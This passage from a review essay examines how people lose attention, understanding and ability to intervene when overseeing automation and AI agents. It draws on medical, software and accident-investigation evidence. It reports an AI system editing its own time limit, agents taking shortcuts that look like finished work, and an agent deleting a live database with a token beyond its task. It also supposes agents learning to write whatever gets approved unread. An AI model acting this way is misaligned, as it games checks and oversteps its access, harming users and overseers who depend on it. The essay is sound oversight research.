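Some of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose are close to ones that others have tested in other settings. They recommend compulsory breaks, and Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. They also recommend that people regularly do some of their work without AI, which has indirect support from the 1996 experiment and from the pilots' trouble with navigation. Another proposal is that users write down their own decision before they see the agent's. This suits a doctor reading a scan better than it suits someone supervising an agent that repairs software, because a person who has worked out how to fix a bug has already done much of the agent's job.

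Other proposals would save overseers' attention by requiring it less often. A developer can set limits within which an agent needs no permission, or have it complete a unit of work and present all the changes together. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests a day and its user has half an hour to review them, which is 30 seconds for each. If fixed rules can safely settle 50 of the requests, the user has three minutes for each of the other ten. The benefit depends on the quality of the rules, because nobody will review a dangerous request that the rules classify as harmless.

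Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring the overseers. If someone's reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading, they may have become quicker at the job, or the agent may have improved so that there is less to find. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, could help to tell these cases apart, but only slowly. With 400 requests a week and one in a hundred altered, planting 20 errors takes five weeks. A reviewer who catches 16 of them scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Their attention could have collapsed in the fourth week without changing the total much.

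Two of the proposed measurements are new. One tracks whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether the agent's style changes as users show signs of tiredness, for example whether its summaries become more confident or easier to skim. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, so that tired users could teach an agent to write whatever gets approved without scrutiny. They do not claim to have observed it.

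They acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge people's performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the window open while doing something else.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and they cite users' own reports of fading attention and the brain recordings from the essay experiment. The comparison with search is stronger than the cited evidence, because those recordings can show little about lasting harm.

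The proposals about roles may be the hardest to carry out. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. A hospital or bank can pay a second person to approve the work, but the shopkeeper who asks an agent to fix the refund program usually has no one else to ask and wants the refunds to go out today.

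## Measurements and fieldwork in hospitals and software teams

Researchers can use records from hospitals and software companies to check whether people work differently after a machine has helped them for a while. But the records only contain what people did, such as finding a growth or approving a command, so researchers still have to infer what those people noticed and understood.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

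In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The standard measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

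Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed when their AI program was off. Four Polish clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021. The program then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

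In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as often as before, but these are too rare for a study of this size to support a firm conclusion about them.

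On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. This was 3 points higher than on the days without AI, but the doctors found less on both kinds of day than they had before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because they compared only work done with and without it.

The detection rate on AI days is also a clue to the cause. In a separate randomised trial, the same program raised detection by about a fifth. The same increase from 22.4% would give about 27%, close to the rate the Polish doctors achieved with its help. The program therefore seems to have helped roughly as much as usual, but from a lower starting point. That would happen if the doctors had become less careful both with and without the program, or if something else in the clinics had changed.

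Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload alone could have lowered the detection rate. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into under 60 and 60 or over.

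The fall also varied by clinic, from about 12 points at the one with the highest initial rate and 8 at the next highest to 4 and 1 at the others. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. A comparison group would have helped, but all four clinics introduced AI within three weeks of each other, and the trial randomised which patients had AI, so no doctors went without it throughout.

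Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling", but they explain the fall by saying that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI, and searching less of the screen is a loss of attention rather than skill.

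### A second study, from Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

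| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. This range barely excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, and the Polish estimate was uncertain, so the studies may not conflict.

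The studies also tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which again would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the program enough to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

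The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last, and they would normally have improved with practice. AI could have slowed their learning without lowering their detection rate. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in performance on examinations without AI, has the same problem.

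The evidence for deskilling in medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that confirming the effect would take more research.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. In early 2026, it asked for the user's approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of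 turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

One interpretation is that people check less as they come to trust the agent, just as laboratory participants checked reliable automation less. With automatic approval, nobody has to look at an action before it happens.

Anthropic prefers another interpretation, in which users change how they supervise. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. A more experienced user moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. This gives the interpretation some support, because people can do that only if they have some idea of what the agent is doing.

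But an interruption rate doesn't show how well users catch errors unless we also know how often the agent needed interrupting. Suppose a new user gives an agent easy tasks. It goes wrong in 6 turns out of 100, and the user stops it in 5 of those 6. A year later, the user gives it harder tasks. It goes wrong in 18 turns out of 100, and the user stops it in 9 of those 18. The interruption rate has risen from 5% to 9%, but the share of errors the user catches has fallen from 83% to 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, but it did not measure how many errors they missed.

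The figures also compare different people. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic reports approvals and interruptions separately, so some of the extra interruptions could come from sessions in which experienced users still approved each action by hand.

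How closely people can watch an agent also depends on how long it works. The typical turn took about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

### Delegating more while knowing more

People who understand their task well may have good reason to let an agent do more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, while one from an expert led to about twelve. Although the agent took fewer actions per instruction for novices, their sessions ended in verified success only 15% of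 the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate or higher expertise.

Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when directing the agent to reconcile accounts. This supports the idea that people can guide a process without following its details, as long as they know what the result should look like.

The measurements are partly circular, however, because an AI model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. Its signs of expertise included whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A user might look more expert just because the session went smoothly. Stanford researchers studied Claude conversations through a programme described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). They found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters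 of the conversations but varied in how much they understood of what Claude produced.

### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they were not approving everything. They may have sensibly decided that the plan deserved more attention than each command. They may also have rejected many plans out of preference, without finding anything dangerous.

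Anthropic also tested people with planted errors. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is some of the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic does not say in the post whether it chose the moment of the switch at random. If it did not, the decline could partly reflect differences between testers, since those who rushed may have got through more requests.

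The company also ran the same commands past an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that got past the checker, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same ones. A tired person therefore adds little protection beyond this checker. These figures don't measure how well a rested expert would do on an important system, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

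Anthropic published the experiment to explain a change in its product. From 14 August 2026, the checker replaced step-by-step human approval as the default for new sessions on several plans. The earlier figures on automatic approval therefore describe users who had to opt in, whereas many new users now get a form of it by default.

### Reviewing other people's code

Software teams have long had another form of oversight, code review, in which a colleague can read a programmer's proposed change to a shared program and comment on particular lines before it goes in. Bodkin and colleagues examined these reviews in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

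The researchers grouped together the changes from 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in some quarter. The paper calls these accounts fleet operators. The researchers divided everyone else's changes by whether they contained traces of AI use. By the end, 17% of all changes contained such traces, but the true share made with AI must be higher because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

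| | Changes reviewed by another person | Comments per thousand lines by June 2026, compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | About 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% |
| Detected AI use | Typically 8 points lower | 36% |
| Fleet operators | Below 30%, from about 50% | Much lower, but from very few comments |

Among projects that were active throughout, the review rate for fleet operators fell less, to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues defined fleet operators by volume alone, so the group may include people who use older kinds of automation.

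The 8-point gap between changes with and without detected AI use disappears when each contributor counts equally. An invented example shows how this can happen. Nine programmers each submit 10 AI-assisted changes, and colleagues review 8 of each 10. A tenth programmer submits 100, and colleagues review 65. Colleagues therefore review 137 of 190 changes, or 72%, which is 8 points below the usual 80%. But the average of the ten programmers' rates is 78.5%, only 1.5 points below the usual rate.

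The amount of unreviewed code entering a program is best measured by counting changes, because the tenth programmer's 35 unreviewed changes are in the program regardless of what the average programmer does. Giving each person equal weight is better for testing whether colleagues treat AI-assisted work differently, and the study offers little sign that they do.

The fall in comments per line is large on any account, but much of it may come from the number of lines. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, or 2.83 times as much. If colleagues wrote exactly as many comments on that person's work as before, the rate would fall to

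1 ÷ 2.83 = 35% of its earlier level.

That is almost the same as the 36% Bodkin and colleagues found for AI-assisted changes. The comparison is rough, because it applies a typical contributor's growth to a rate for the whole group, and the rate covers only changes that someone reviewed. But it suggests that reviewers may be making about as many comments as before, even though the amount of code has nearly tripled.

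Comments per line can fall even when people understand the code just as well. A reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say. AI tools may correct the spelling mistakes and untidy formatting that used to attract comments, and colleagues may discuss a design in a meeting before anyone writes the code. Some generated code is also repetitive and needs little discussion. A reviewer can also leave ten comments on variable names without understanding what the program does.

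Bodkin and colleagues accept that falling counts do not prove poor understanding, nor stable counts good understanding. They recommend using the counts to decide where to look more closely. The large drop for changes with no detected AI use also makes it hard to blame AI alone, although some of those changes probably involved undetected AI.

### Scientists working out what an agent did

Counts of reviews and interruptions show little of what people do when they check a machine's work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary laboratory tasks such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a results file.

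The team wants to know whether an agent can do a task in a way that scientists would accept as sound. They run it under fixed conditions without watching it continuously, then study its output and the record of its steps. Sometimes an agent seemed to have finished the task, but closer inspection showed it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Sometimes the problem was in the test, because the reference answer was wrong or the wording of the instructions had changed what the scientists were testing.

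Passi and Singh explain the difficulty by distinguishing a method from the way an agent works. A method is an agreed procedure that other scientists can repeat and challenge, whereas an agent makes up part of its procedure as it goes and may replace a step or discard a measurement without mentioning it in the result. A biologist who receives a convincing plot has handed over some of the judgement as well as the labour, and therefore has to reconstruct how the agent made the plot before relying on it.

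In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. Someone who saw only the finished experiment would not have known that the limit had failed.

Passi and Singh set out conditions for effective oversight similar to those of Sterz and colleagues, and hold developers and employers responsible for meeting them. They want developers to build in deliberate points of friction, where users can inspect or redirect the work, and employers to give overseers enough time, training and authority to act.

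Fieldwork like this can reveal problems nobody had thought to count, such as an agent reaching an acceptable answer by an unacceptable route, but it cannot show how common they are. These scientists were also unusual overseers because their work was to find the agents' failures, whereas a biologist with a paper due next week might accept the same plot after a glance.

### What none of them measured

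The four main sources cover different parts of oversight:

| | Attention | Understanding | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Inferred from adenomas found | Not measured | Not measured |
| Anthropic, on agent autonomy | Inferred from approvals and interruptions | Not measured | Counted, without knowing how often it was needed |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Inferred from reviews and comments | Not measured | Comments counted, but not whether they improved the code |
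| Passi and Singh | Described in one laboratory | Described through efforts to reconstruct an agent's work | Discussed, but the team mostly checked after the agent had finished |

The four studies agree most on attention, since all of them give some reason to think that people do not look closely at everything a machine does. But the three sets of counts leave out what people missed, so nobody knows how many adenomas the Polish doctors overlooked, how many of the agents' errors got past their users, or how many faults the reviewers let through. Anthropic did plant a known number of dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers, but the setting was artificial.

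The evidence on understanding is even weaker. Shen and Tamkin gave programmers a quiz after an hour's work, but none of these workplace studies systematically tested whether people could explain a system or predict what it would do next. They also didn't follow the consequences long enough to count later cancers, software failures or withdrawn scientific results. A software company could start to fill this gap by picking accepted changes at random a month later and asking the people who approved them to explain the code and repair a fault planted in a test copy, both without AI. It could then check whether people who had left fewer comments did worse.

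## Investigations of failures that people noticed too late

Accident investigators can often establish what people missed, which most of the workplace studies could not count. They have logs, recordings and testimony, and can spend months studying a few hours of events.

### Royal Majesty: every check relied on one receiver

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using positions that a GPS receiver calculated from satellite signals. Half an hour after departure, the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land. The two positions were within about a mile of each other.

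At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, a loose antenna cable interrupted the satellite signal, and by 13:12 the signal was permanently lost. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed without accounting for sideways drift from wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a display about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all later testified that they had not seen them.

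The crew had three apparent checks on the receiver, and none was independent of it. Officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS. The radar screen showed the ship on its planned route, but it also took the ship's position from the GPS. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now making the same estimate from the same compass and speed readings, so the two agreed.

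Wind and sea pushed the ship west by about half a nautical mile an hour. The signs that something was wrong came on the second evening:

- **18:45.** The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the sun kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. He told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.
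- **About 20:30.** Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket Island, which ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer, now in charge of the watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
- **21:45 and 22:00.** The captain asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. He said yes both times, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
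- **Shortly after 22:10.** A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again took no action.
- **22:25.** The ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket and 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. For most of those 33 hours, any officer could have corrected the course in minutes. The Loran-C receiver showed the true position. The officer had set one radar to a range too short to show Nantucket, and the second was off because the weather was good. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the crew 40 minutes before the grounding.

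The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment. The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read that marker. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the loud alarm, so the officers had learned to rely on the alarm instead of the small display. The autopilot's manual warned of a danger that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

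### The 2003 blackout: no alarms, so no problem

On 14 August 2003 a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces the start to northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid.

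Grid operators have to keep enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of any one power station or line. After a loss, the rules gave them 30 minutes to restore that margin. FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to learn of losses.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's offices |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large generating unit shuts down | Operators do not analyse what a further loss would do |
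| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | The alarm software stalls, and no further alarms arrive |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company phones about it at 14:32, but the operators have seen nothing |
| 14:41–14:54 | | The computer running the alarms fails, followed by its backup; automatic pages alert the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
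| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and stays disconnected | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main machine and think they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and stays disconnected | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The line that touched a tree at 14:27 disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that something is "seriously sick" |
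| About 16:06 | Failures begin to spread across the region | |

The backup computer failed because the system had moved the alarm program onto it while the program was still stalled. Nothing warned the operators that the alarm system had stopped. The rest of the monitoring system was still collecting accurate data for most of this time, so the operators could have found the missing lines by checking its screens one by one if they had known to look.

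The operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. When the neighbouring company called again at 15:19, an operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. This was an error of omission like those in Skitka's experiment, except that people outside the control room kept supplying contrary evidence. A nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, and other offices asked about possible line failures. The operators began to suspect trouble at about 15:35, but thought it was probably on someone else's system.

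A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was supposed to provide a second line of defence. At about noon, one of its analysts switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the grid so that he could fix a fault. He fixed it, but forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. The coordinator did not have the program and its related warning tool fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to spread.

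FirstEnergy could have relieved its lines by cutting off some customers. The Task Force modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, out of the roughly 12,000 the company was supplying. Such cuts might not have saved the line that disconnected at 15:41, because it was already touching a tree, but they would have kept another major line in service.

Working alarms might not have been enough. The line that failed at 15:32 did so only 26 minutes after the one that failed at 15:05, so operators who had noticed the first failure immediately would still have been within their 30-minute limit. Long before its operators lost track of the grid that afternoon, the company had understood the grid poorly, and it had not properly studied how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to falling voltage.

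### Knight Capital: a fix that made things worse

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

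The trouble began with an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when it had filled a customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. With that setting on, seven servers would run the new code, while the eighth would run Power Peg with no counter to stop it.

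Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

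As soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring program did not display that limit and could not block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they were coming from.

Knight's technology team then tried a natural fix, which was to undo the latest change. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old Power Peg code active on those servers too, and they began to malfunction in the same way.

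Disconnecting SMARS would not have required a diagnosis, but it would have interrupted Knight's business with customers. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to accept that interruption. The order does not explain how Knight eventually stopped the trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

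Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It added safeguards to that system but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Robodebt: a program that worked as designed

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Its central fault was a calculation called income averaging. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their pay for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. They therefore appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they reported no income, and to have to repay benefits they were entitled to.

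According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the idea for Robodebt dates from 2014, and shortly before Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that from July 2015 to November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by a later government, counts more than 500,000 victims.

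The same statement says that ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The statement comes from the former ministers' political opponents, but the public inquiry also criticised the scheme severely. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that, according to the report, people knew from the beginning that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law.

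The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the roles of government lawyers, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, which might have stopped the scheme. A catalogue summary of its report describes these as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

The Federal Court finally found Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June.

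Closer monitoring of the program would have done little good, because the program was applying the rule its designers had chosen. An official who carefully checked a thousand debts against that rule might have found no errors. Finding the fault required comparing the rule with the law or listening to the people who received the notices, and people had done both.

Ministers and senior officials also kept the power to intervene, as the government showed when it cancelled the debts. Robodebt was therefore mainly a failure to act on what people already knew. Complacency, which can explain why the Royal Majesty's officers missed two small abbreviations, cannot explain why a government continued with a policy after repeated warnings. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the ministers and officials lacked the willingness to prevent harm.

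Robodebt also tests Lindblom's hope that watchdogs will catch the mistakes of small, practical policies. Australia had several watchdogs, and the people who objected eventually got the policy reversed, but it took more than four years. For most of that time, the government kept demanding money that people did not owe.

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

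To delete the volume, which contained the live database, the agent used an access token (a kind of digital key) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, rental firms had spent Saturday dealing with customers at their counters without any record of the bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the missing records from payments, calendars and emails.

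Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane also confirmed the recovery.

The two companies disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered tokens with more limited access, but concedes that the setup process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token too much access. Crane also wrote that the deletion had destroyed the backups. According to Abdelwahab, it only made them look unavailable, and Railway kept copies elsewhere for disasters. The recovery supports Railway on that point, though it came too late for the Saturday customers.

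When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself (*PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*). The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it after the event in answer to an accusing question. The deletion itself is much better established, because Crane and Railway both published the command.

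The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop, even someone watching the screen. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the route the agent used did not. Crane responded in ten minutes, which would have left plenty of time to undo the deletion if the same delay had applied. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

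### Which loss came first

The five cases lasted from nine seconds to more than four years, so speed alone cannot explain them.

| Case | What the people in charge lost first | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Attention | 33 hours | The ship ran aground |
| 2003 blackout | Attention that afternoon, after years of poor understanding | Just under 2 hours from the alarm failure | The grid failed |
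| Knight Capital | Understanding of what was on the servers | About 45 minutes of trading | Knight stopped sending orders |
| Robodebt | None of the three | More than 4 years | A court case |
| PocketOS | Understanding of what the token could do | 9 seconds | The deletion finished |

The order depends partly on where the account begins. The Royal Majesty's officers failed to notice a message during the voyage, but before they left port they probably did not understand that their alarm could miss this kind of GPS failure. If they had, they might have looked at the display. On that reading, the case belongs with Knight Capital, where a gap in understanding did no harm for years, until something else changed.

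In most of these cases, people could still intervene after they had stopped paying attention or no longer understood what was happening. The ship's officers could turn the wheel and FirstEnergy could disconnect customers, but they did not know they needed to. Knight's staff knew something was wrong and still made it worse. PocketOS was the only case in which people could not intervene once the harmful action had begun. They had lost that ability earlier, when they connected the agent to a system that deleted data immediately.

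Each case calls for a different remedy. An independent position check would have helped the ship, and an alarm for the alarm system would have helped FirstEnergy. Knight needed a rule to stop trading even before anyone had found the cause, and PocketOS needed a delay. None of these would have ended Robodebt. That required someone in authority to act on a warning, or someone outside the government who could force it to act. Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the blackout far better than Robodebt, whose harm did not depend on any surprising interaction between parts.

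### What accident reports leave out

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that a ship was heading for Nantucket will see what red lights on the port side meant. That night, the lights were one report among others on a watch that seemed to be going normally. By an unlucky coincidence, the wrong buoy also appeared close to when and where the chief officer expected the right one.

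Investigators can allow for hindsight. Two fishing boats saw the Royal Majesty in the wrong place, and one called it by radio nearly two hours before the grounding. The NTSB nevertheless thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded, because the call did not sound urgent and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was. The Task Force was similarly careful about a note in a FirstEnergy operator's log that mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14. The note might show that someone knew at once, but the operator could have added it later.

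How often similar signs turn out to mean nothing also matters. Suppose a control room gets ten puzzling calls a day and one in 5,000 concerns a serious failure. Operators will get such a call about once every 500 days, after thousands that came to nothing, whereas investigators start with the call that mattered. The 97 emails at Knight are hard to judge because the SEC does not say how many similar messages staff received on ordinary mornings. This objection applies less to Robodebt, since people warned about the scheme itself while it was running.

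A bigger problem is that investigators choose their cases because something went badly wrong. Suppose ten ships run aground after losing their satellite signal, and in every case the officers had trusted the display. The ten accident reports would look the same whether crews had caught 990 of 1,000 such failures (99%) or 10 of 20 (50%).

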